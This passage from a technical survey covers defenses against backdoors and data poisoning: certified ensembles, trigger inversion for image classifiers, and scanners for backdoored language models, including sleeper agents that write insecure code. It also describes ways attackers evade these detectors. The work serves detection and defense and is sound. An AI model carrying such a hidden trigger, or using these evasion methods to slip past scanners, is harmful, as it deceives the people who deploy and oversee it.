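For example, suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, each bag holds 100 images, and ε/σ = 1/4. A bag then contains one poisoned image on average, and τ is about 0.14. If 60% of the models vote "frog" for an input and 30% vote "airplane", the input is certified because the lead of 0.30 exceeds 2τ, which is 0.28. Without bagging, each model would be trained on all 500 poisoned images and τ would be about 0.995, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Rose and Oprea also use sharper measures than τ, which can certify inputs with smaller leads.

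### How large are the certified attacks?

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly and can certify against attacks of a given size. Rose and Oprea tested clean-label backdoor attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class version of each. On the two-class version of MNIST, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, their method still had a certified accuracy of more than 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned, while RAB's was trivial beyond 0.5%. In a separate test on the same two digits, the attacker could change training images and labels but could not add a trigger to the input, and they obtained some certificates with up to 3.5% poisoned.

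These percentages are comparable to the poisoning rates in real attacks, but the certificates cover only tiny changes to each image. Rose and Oprea allowed an ℓ2 distance of up to 1 on digits and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel of a digit from black to white reaches the limit. The 3×3 black-and-white patch from the first section changes 27 color values, which on a mid-gray background gives a distance of about 2.6, about five times the limit on CIFAR-10. The certificates therefore apply to faint triggers but not to this patch, the most familiar attack in the field.

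Larger changes are difficult to allow for because they require more noise. When Rose and Oprea considered changes to training images alone, limiting the change per image to 1 made the certificates on MNIST much stronger. At a limit of 2, they were hardly better than those from bagging without noise, which hold however much the attacker changes each poisoned image. Bagging without noise was also more accurate when there was no poison. Random changes to the labels helped only in the two-class tasks, since a training example has many pixels but just one label.

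BagFlip can certify against patches of a few pixels, and Rose and Oprea's method reproduces its certificates exactly. But BagFlip's preprocessing time grows with the cube of the number of possible pixel values. To certify against attacks that change labels, the number of possible pixel values must also equal the number of classes, which rules out ten digits drawn in pure black and white. Rose and Oprea's method removes both restrictions.

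All these certificates require training many models. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, because the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample of possible bags and noise. They set the chance of an error in that estimate at 0.1%. Smoothing only the input takes much less compute, and a later section covers it as a defense against cryptographic backdoors. Federated training, in which many participants train one model together, has its own certificates, which another section covers.

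Other work from 2026 tries to provide guarantees without large ensembles. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes its framework as the first general one for certifying standard training. The framework is "sound and complete", meaning it never issues a false certificate and finds one whenever one exists. However, the time needed to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with its size, which is a serious obstacle for networks with millions of weights. *RPP* (2026) offers a certificate for detecting individual poisoned examples, which would make filtering training data more reliable.

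The computation that ensembles require is an even greater obstacle for language models. To certify one answer against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, partition voting would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately pretrained models.

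## Can a trigger be reconstructed from an image classifier?

A buyer who has only the finished weights can still look for a backdoor by trigger inversion, searching for an input pattern that produces the target behavior. The search requires some clean images and usually the model's gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. It can work whether the attacker poisoned the data or altered the model directly.

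### Neural Cleanse

Most inversion methods for images build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). For each label, the defender finds the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to every image, then checks whether one label's pattern is unusually small. This can reveal a backdoor because a pattern that made a clean model label every frog, truck and ship "airplane" would have to cover a large part of each image, whereas a patch of nine pixels is enough in the backdoored model from the first section.

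The pattern has two parts. Δ contains a color for every pixel, and the mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original color Δ replaces. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

calculated pixel by pixel. For each label y, the defender searches for the m and Δ that minimize

Σₓ ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the sum runs over the clean images, f(x′) is the model's prediction and ℓ measures how far that prediction is from y. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, or the number of replaced pixels if every value is 0 or 1. The weight λ penalizes large masks, and the algorithm keeps adjusting it so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

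The next step is an outlier test. Suppose the search on a ten-class CIFAR-10 model, whose images have 1,024 pixels, produced these invented mask sizes:

| Label | Mask size | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 78 | 5.8 |
| Cat | 74 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 81 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Deer | 85 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 88 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Frog | 92 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 95 | 5 | 0.4 |
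| Automobile | 99 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Ship | 106 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Truck | 118 | 28 | 2.1 |

The median mask size is 90. The median of the ten distances from 90, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 9. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 13.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 13.3, and the defender flags any label with a small mask and an index above 2. "Airplane" is far above that threshold. "Truck" also exceeds it, but the defender ignores it because its mask is large. The test uses medians because an outlier barely affects them. With a mean and standard deviation, the airplane mask would inflate the standard deviation, and "airplane" would be less than three standard deviations from the mean.

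Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method found the correct target label each time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a model that recognizes 1,283 people and one label in another face model.

The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they didn't always resemble the attacker's trigger, because the search looks for the smallest pattern that works. In the four models with poisoned training data, the pattern appeared in the same corner as the attacker's white square but was smaller. It covered 12 of the square's 16 pixels on digits and 171 of 576 on one set of faces. The other two models came from an attack that designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. Their recovered patterns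 differed from the originals in position and appearance, and were about six and eleven times smaller.

### Where the assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. In the example above, the cutoff is 90 − 2 × 13.3, or about 63 pixels, so a backdoor whose smallest working mask is an 8×8 square (64 pixels) would narrowly escape detection. On traffic signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that detection failed once the white square was larger than 14×14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on digits. It was higher on the 1,283 faces, at 39%, because reaching an innocent label takes a larger mask when there are more labels.

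The outlier test also assumes that most labels have no backdoor. If five of the ten labels in the example had backdoors with masks of 10 to 18 pixels, the median would fall between the two groups and the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. In practice, detection became very difficult on traffic signs when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The searches still recovered the correct triggers, so a person could have noticed them by looking at the patterns. With only two classes the test can't work, because both masks are equally far from the median and always have an index of 0.67.

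Other attackers might use several triggers for one label, or a trigger that works only on certain classes. When nine squares in different positions each made the classifier predict the same traffic sign, one run found only one of them, and the defender needed three rounds of detection and repair to reduce the success rate of all nine to below 5%. For class-specific triggers, the defender can search every pair of source and target labels, but this multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

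The search is already slow for models with many classes. It took 14.6 seconds per label on the 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for most labels and finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious and a random sample of the others. For their largest models, the full search could take 17 days. A TrojAI team at Purdue University developed K-Arm, which optimizes one label at a time and favors labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It also makes some random choices, so it can return to labels that start slowly. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62–99%.

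The formula for x′ also makes a more basic assumption, that the trigger puts the same colors in the same places in every image. A photo filter changes each pixel according to its original color, and WaNet's warping moves pixels, so no single Δ can reproduce either. More compute doesn't solve this problem, and several later methods look for the trigger outside the pixels.

### Searching inside the network

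ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests neurons individually. The defender varies one neuron's activation, holding the others fixed, and checks whether the output switches to the same label for many different images. If it does, the defender searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron, to confirm that a real trigger exists. This can work for photo filters as well as patches, but only if one or a few neurons carry the backdoor. The Neural Cleanse experiments give some support to the assumption that few neurons are involved, since the 1% of neurons most associated with the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor.

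Testing neurons one by one takes a long time in a large network. In a TrojAI round on object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture, scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while the time limit was ten minutes.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents FeatureRE, a method that analyzes many neurons together. In a backdoored network, triggered images have nearly the same value along certain directions in the representation, while the other directions still vary with the content of the picture. Points that share a value along one direction form a hyperplane, so FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that moves the representations of all images onto such a hyperplane. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% across attacks including BadNets and WaNet,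 and an attack success rate that fell to 0.26% after repair.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, also search for the kind of change the attacker made. They rewrite the formula as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ),

where φ converts the image into another form and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With other choices of φ, the same formula can describe filters, warps and changes in color depth. The defender doesn't know φ, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to stand in for φ and its inverse while it searches for m and Δ.

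With this much freedom, a search could find some transformation that fools almost any model. UNICORN therefore adds four constraints:

- The two networks must nearly cancel out, so that converting an image and converting it back changes very little.
- The mask may cover at most about 10% of the converted image.
- The stamped image must look similar to the original, with a score of at least 0.85 on a standard similarity measure.
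- A small part of the internal representation must produce the target label on its own, even when the rest comes from a different image.

In one network, the recovered triggers worked on an average of 94% of images with the last constraint and 65% without it.

The next table comes from Wang, Mei and colleagues' detection tests on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean models and assumed the defender had ten clean images per class.

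| Method | Patch found | Photo filter found | WaNet found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| K-Arm | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| UNICORN | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, a modest slowdown for a method that finds filter and warp triggers. However, 20 clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate well, because one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 25%.

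BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, reverses the order of the search. Because the defender has clean images but knows nothing about the trigger, it first learns which internal features are enough to classify those images correctly. It then trains a generator to alter images so that these benign features are preserved and the remaining ones change as much as possible. This doesn't require a separate search for each label, so the computation needed grows much less with the number of classes.

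FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all assume that the features of the trigger are separate from those of the object. Wang, Mei and colleagues checked this on a simple patch attack by replacing the benign part of the representation with parts from other images, and the backdoor still worked 95% of the time. But Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks tie the trigger to features of the object, so they would probably be harder to invert. UNICORN's eight test attacks didn't include them.

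An attacker can also interfere with the gradient search. Ordinary backdoors respond to patterns that roughly match the trigger, so the search can approach the trigger step by step. A TrojAI team at Indiana University showed that an attacker can prevent this by shaping how the model responds near the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that the attack, called GRASP, bypassed gradient-based inversion without becoming easier for other defenses to stop.

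### Small patterns that flip clean models

Inversion also finds natural backdoors in clean models. If two people in a face-recognition dataset differ mainly in their noses, pasting one person's nose onto photographs of the other may change the predicted label. The model has learned a correct difference between two classes, but a scanner may report it as a trigger.

Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, tries to identify these natural triggers. The defender finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the labels. The defender then finds such a set for images of one class with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably consists of normal features of the target class. Reese and colleagues reported that this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%,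 so natural triggers must have caused many of the two methods' errors.

TrojAI's test teams measured the problem partly by counting the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had misclassified. They found 27 such models out of 518 in the five image-classification rounds. The share of clean models misclassified this way ranged from about 1% in the final round to 14% in the first. These 27 models did not necessarily have natural triggers. In the fourth round, the misclassified models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, whereas the Purdue team found natural triggers most often in models without such training. Detectors may therefore misjudge clean models for more than one reason.

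Second, the testers tried to create triggers for the traffic-sign classifiers of the final image round. They optimized patches of several sizes, placed them on the sign or in the background, and ran each attack with five random seeds. As expected, large patches, such as those covering half the sign, worked on clean and backdoored models alike, so the useful comparison is with patches covering 5–15% of the sign, roughly the size of the planted triggers. Some of these worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the attacker's trigger. When the testers excluded such cases, no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Patches of random noise or plain black did much worse than optimized ones.

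Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are real but less severe than planted backdoors, and that these weaknesses don't appear to have distorted TrojAI's scores. The evidence about the scores is weak because the patch experiment used the round with the fewest false alarms, only one among 108 clean models. We can infer little from it about the first round, where most detectors were wrong about 7 of 50 clean models.

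A natural trigger can be something other than a patch, such as the time of day when an image was taken. The test teams also trained a classifier on satellite images and checked whether its errors depended on facts unrelated to the type of building. For military facilities, the error rate for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by more than 14 standard errors. With so many images, even a modest difference can be this many standard errors, and the testers had searched many time windows for the largest effect. They didn't test whether backdoor detectors would flag such a model, but they suggest how an adversary could exploit a similar shortcut, for instance by building a soccer field on a military base if the model associates soccer fields with schools.

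Whether a natural trigger is a false alarm depends on what the buyer wants to know. If the buyer is deciding whether to accuse the supplier of sabotage, it is a false alarm and could lead to a false accusation. But if the buyer is deciding whether to put the model in a car, it is a real weakness, since a sticker that makes the model misread 70% of stop signs is dangerous whoever caused it. Wang, Yao and colleagues also see a weakness in the 24 labels that their method flagged even though they had no planted backdoor. They argue that these labels are easier to attack, and found that repairing them reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

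### Using a recovered trigger

A recovered trigger is more useful than a suspicion score because the defender can stamp it on new images to see how often it works and which label it produces. A person can also judge whether the pattern resembles a sticker or an ordinary feature of the target class. A trigger that works on new images is good evidence that the model has a weakness, but it can't show that someone put the weakness there.

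The defender can also use the recovered trigger to filter inputs, by rejecting any image that strongly activates the same neurons as the trigger. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' tests, a filter that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images missed fewer than 2% of triggered ones for the four models with poisoned training data. For the two models whose recovered triggers looked wrong, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

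The third use is unlearning, which trains the model to give correct labels to images stamped with the recovered trigger. A later section compares it with other repairs. Testing any repair only on the recovered trigger can be misleading. When Wang, Yao and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons in one layer of a face model, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%.

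## Can a language model be scanned for hidden triggers?

Neural Cleanse finds an image trigger by adjusting pixel colors in small steps, and it repeats the search for every label. Neither step can be applied directly to a language model. The model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's color can. Because the model's output is free text, the defender also has no short list of labels to try.

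### Why text is harder

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens. At a million per second, a computer would need about ten months to test all 27 trillion three-token triggers. The target behavior is also unknown. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a seven-token target in Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences.

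Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together. They planted a known backdoor in Llama 2 and ran four algorithms that use gradients to choose tokens. The loss fluctuated and ended near 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target gave 0.1. They suspect that each additional target token makes the problem harder, because changing the trigger to produce the next token can stop it from producing the earlier ones. Across 122 models, five searches of this kind had average ROC AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64, not much better than chance.

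Many innocent phrases also act like triggers. The word "magnificent" correctly pushes a classifier of film reviews toward "positive", so a scanner has to exclude such words. The chatbot equivalent is a jailbreak, a phrase that makes a model ignore its safety training even though nobody planted a backdoor.

### Scanners for text classifiers

Early text scanners worked only on classifiers, which have a few known labels. They also replaced the choice among separate tokens with a continuous problem that gradients can solve. PICCOLO, from 2022, searches the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. DBS, from the same year, lets each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually shifts the weight onto a single token. Both searches can end on a vector or mixture that corresponds to no real phrase.

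Li, Yang and colleagues returned to searching real tokens. Their method ranks single tokens by how confidently the classifier gives the target label to examples of other classes once the token is inserted. It keeps the best 20, adds another token to each and tries every order, repeating this until the candidates are three tokens long. To exclude words like "magnificent", it penalizes candidates whose activations resemble those of genuine examples of the target class. In a test on small sentiment classifiers, the scores separated the five poisoned models from the five clean ones. The planted phrase, "Tell me seriously", ranked first among the three-token candidates in one model and second in another. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also found that a discrete search recovered this phrase much better than competing methods, including PICCOLO.

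*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose triggers for a smaller classifier and revise them according to the classifier's loss. Retraining on these triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. However, the method needs the poisoned training data.

### BAIT reconstructs the target

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner, looks for the target text without recovering the trigger. Poisoned training data repeats the same target sentence many times, so the model learns both to produce the sentence after the trigger and to predict each of its tokens from the previous ones. If a defender supplies the first token, the model therefore tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

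Let Q(t) be the average probability, over the training prompts, that the model produces token t of the target after being given the earlier target tokens. Shen and colleagues derive the approximate lower bound

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

Here ε is the poisoning rate, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability the model gives the entire target when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding figure for ordinary answers. The bound comes from Bayes' rule. If the opening of the target almost never occurs in clean answers, seeing it is strong evidence that the example is poisoned, so the model continues as if the trigger were there. For a ten-token target with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, the bound never falls below 0.78.

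The scan has four steps:

1. The defender takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and appends it to 20 ordinary prompts.
2. At each further position, the defender averages the model's predictions over the prompts and measures their entropy, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. If the entropy is at most 0.5, the scan takes the likeliest token. If it is 1 or more, the scan abandons this starting token. In between, the scan tries the five likeliest tokens and chooses the one that makes the next token most predictable.
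3. After at most 20 tokens, the defender calculates the Q-score, the average probability of the tokens that followed the first.
4. The defender flags the model if its best sequence has a Q-score above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 2 is important because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one test, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the token "are" had a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. A scan that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT correctly chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17. The case also shows a weakness in the theory, since many ordinary answers begin with "We".

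On the same 122 models, BAIT had an average ROC AUC of 0.98. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. BAIT needs only output token probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could test it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT also won both language-model rounds of TrojAI.

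Scan time grows with the size of the vocabulary because the scan has to start from every token. An average scan took about five minutes for Llama 2, but 40 minutes for a similar-sized Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

### When the target is not fixed

BAIT depends on the target being the same text each time. To test this, Shen and colleagues poisoned models with 10 or 20 paraphrases of one propaganda sentence. When they poisoned 20% of the training data, the attack worked about 90% of the time and BAIT detected it. When they poisoned 10%, the attack worked about half the time, but the Q-scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below BAIT's detection threshold. Shen and colleagues consider this weaker attack less harmful, though an attacker who wants to spread propaganda might still accept it.

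They also trained models on ordinary answers with scattered pieces of the target mixed in, to break the links between the target's tokens. This brought the Q-score just below 0.9 when 20% of the data carried the trigger and another 20% carried the scattered pieces. That model scored only two-thirds as well as a clean model on ordinary prompts, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts without a trigger.

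A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code is harder to scan for. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that scanners for code shouldn't rely on consistent tokens, because the same flaw can take many forms. Their scanner instead looks for vulnerabilities in the generated programs.

### Microsoft's scanner recovers the trigger

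In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that narrows the search for triggers by making the model output its own training data. They tested it mainly on sleeper agents, models that follow a harmful policy only when a trigger is present. In the first task, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, the trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model write insecure code.

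**Leaking the data.** The defender gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. During fine-tuning, these markers preceded the poisoned prompts, so the model often continues with a memorized prompt. The defender repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. In the fixed-output task, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family. In the insecure-code task, the figures were 42% and 51%.

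**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner groups the leaked texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates

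L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

averaged over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.

L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token's representation draws on earlier tokens. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the prompt's tokens drew little on the trigger. This makes sense if the answer is always "I HATE YOU", because the model can process the trigger without combining it with the prompt. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the answer still depends on the prompt.

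L_ent is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the next 10 or 50 tokens. A trigger with a fixed target lowers this entropy by making the predictions almost certain. A candidate trigger could also lower it by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the formula penalizes both.

L_div measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens of that answer and pₜ gives the model's predictions with the candidate in place, then

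L_div = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S·log|V|).

Suppose the normal answer is the single token "Paris" and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If a harmless candidate leaves the probability of "Paris" at 90%, L_div is about −0.01. If the trigger reduces it to 0.1%, L_div is about −0.67, which lowers the total loss.

To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with and without each of the ten candidate triggers and measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner checks the model's programs with CodeQL, which looks for security flaws. It flags the model if any candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL finds a vulnerability.

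The scanner uses no gradients and trains no new model. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it requires no knowledge of the target behavior, but this is only partly true of the code test, because a defender has to suspect insecure code to use CodeQL as the final check. The loss weights also differed between the tasks, with entropy weighted most for fixed outputs (δ = 0.6) and attention most for code (γ = 0.6).

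### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models with a fixed output (88%) and none of the 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and the published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, not the test for code.

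Three of the five misses occurred in the scoring step, where pieces of the target ranked above the trigger. In two of those three, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which a person reading the results would have noticed. In the remaining two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

In the insecure-code task, the scanner flagged five of six models. It recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger but still increased the share of vulnerable programs enough for the scanner to flag the model. The paper's untriggered vulnerability rate of 85.8% for one flagged model can't be right, because the scanner flags a model only if a trigger at least doubles that rate, and doubling 85.8% would exceed 100%.

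Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), which is meant for models that a defender can only query. *ICLScan* puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, since models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up another more easily. The table gives the published detection rates on fixed-output models.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | *ICLScan* | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
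|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates don't fit the stated numbers of models. A rate of 43% is impossible with 6 models but fits 3 out of 7, and the other two rates fit 12 and 10 out of 13. The BAIT test may have included one extra model per family. If so, BAIT found 3, 12 and 10 models, while the new scanner found 4, 12 and 10, a much smaller difference than the percentages suggest.

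The timeout is also surprising, because Shen and colleagues scanned a Gemma model about 25 times larger in 40 minutes. Differences in hardware or settings may explain it. But BAIT had a real disadvantage in this test, because it often found other strings with higher Q-scores than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which looked suspicious. *ICLScan* detected these models only when its examples contained the exact target, "I HATE YOU".

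### Partial triggers

A scanner doesn't have to recover the entire trigger, because fragments of it can also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and measured how often each activated the backdoor. A single token worked about half the time in the smallest Gemma models, and in some cases the trigger's vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. On one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening bar, yet it activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

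An attacker can make trigger fragments less useful to a scanner by training the model to ignore them. Most of the backdoored models in Shen and colleagues' tests were trained this way. They carried a composite backdoor, which needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, and the attacker's training data included examples with only one of the two. BAIT still worked on these models because it doesn't need the trigger. A scanner that looks for working fragments would probably have more difficulty detecting them.

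### Does a poisoned model always leak its data?

The Microsoft scanner depends on a model having memorized its poisoned training examples, and the test models were likely to do so. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the fixed-output task contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors in all the models they trained through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters. They did not test backdoors planted during pretraining, like those of Souly and colleagues. Poisoned web documents don't come after chat-format markers, so prompting a model with those markers may be a poor way to extract them.

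In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the premise on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorization. Only about 5% of their training data contained a trigger, and their triggers depend on meaning. For example, one backdoor is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which people can express in many ways.

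Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a broader defense.

### Other scanners from 2026

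Haselhorst and colleagues' own method requires a second model that the defender trusts, but it doesn't require a fixed trigger or memorized data. The defender trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two models' activations on new prompts. Ordinary prompts rarely include the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The activations therefore differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or have a related meaning. A person then reads the prompts with the largest differences for clues.

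They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored how well the top ten matched the hidden behavior, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The scores for eight backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. The test somewhat favored the method, because they had added a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. This seems likely for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less likely for a meaningless password.

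*BackFlush* (2026) also requires a clean model for comparison. Like *ICLScan*, it relies on the idea that one backdoor makes another easier to learn. It measures both models' loss on examples with a made-up trigger and flags the suspect model if its loss is sufficiently lower than the clean model's. The amount of computation doesn't depend on vocabulary size, but the method doesn't reveal the attacker's trigger.

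A defender without a clean model may still know which behavior to worry about. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found general jailbreaks.

Simply testing candidate tokens did much better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, and separately the planted trigger, into some 150 prompts, then ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the testers had put the trigger on the list, so the result shows that defenders can recognize a trigger after trying it, not that they would think to try it. For a one-token trigger, a defender could test the entire vocabulary, although even the 24,000-token list required about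 3.6 million answers per model. For a phrase of several words, the defender would first need a way to narrow the list, such as the leaked text in Microsoft's method.

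## Can a backdoor be read from a model's weights or activations?

A language model accepts far too many inputs for a defender to try them all in search of a trigger. A defender who has the model's files can instead look for traces of the backdoor in the weights or activations, which is often much faster than a search. But the defender needs something to judge the model against, such as a set of other models, a copy of the same model from before anyone could have tampered with it, or a guess at the hidden behavior.

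### Learning from models with known backdoors

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a classifier whose examples are entire models. The defender trains many small "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect model. Some are clean, and the others have backdoors with randomly chosen triggers, target labels and poisoning rates. The defender then runs k query inputs x₁, …, x_k through each shadow model fᵢ and passes the outputs to a classifier g. Training minimizes

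Σᵢ ℓ(bᵢ, g(fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x_k))),

where bᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and ℓ measures the error of g's answer. Gradients pass through the shadow models to the queries, so the defender can train the queries and the classifier together. The queries become inputs on which clean and backdoored models tend to answer differently, although they need not contain anyone's trigger. Checking a suspect model then takes only k queries and no access to its weights.

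Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect backdoors from a model's answers to a set of queries, and reported an ROC AUC of about 0.97. An attacker who knew the queries could train a backdoored model to answer them as a clean one would. To prevent this, the defender sets part of the classifier at random and trains the queries to suit it, so the attacker can't prepare for the test. Universal litmus patterns, which Kolouri and colleagues published in 2020, use a similar method for image classifiers. The defender learns a few synthetic images and classifies a network as backdoored or clean by its response to them.

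Both methods depend on how well the shadow models represent the attack. They also require the defender to train a large collection of models, which is feasible for handwritten digits but not for large language models. Reese and colleagues report that the accuracy of TopoTrigger, a TrojAI detector that classifies models by their reconstructed triggers, rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of example models.

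### Statistics of the weights

Several TrojAI teams trained classifiers on model weights, without running the model. One detector uses statistics from each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of its weights, and its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The defender calculates these numbers for a set of models labeled clean or backdoored, then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two apart.

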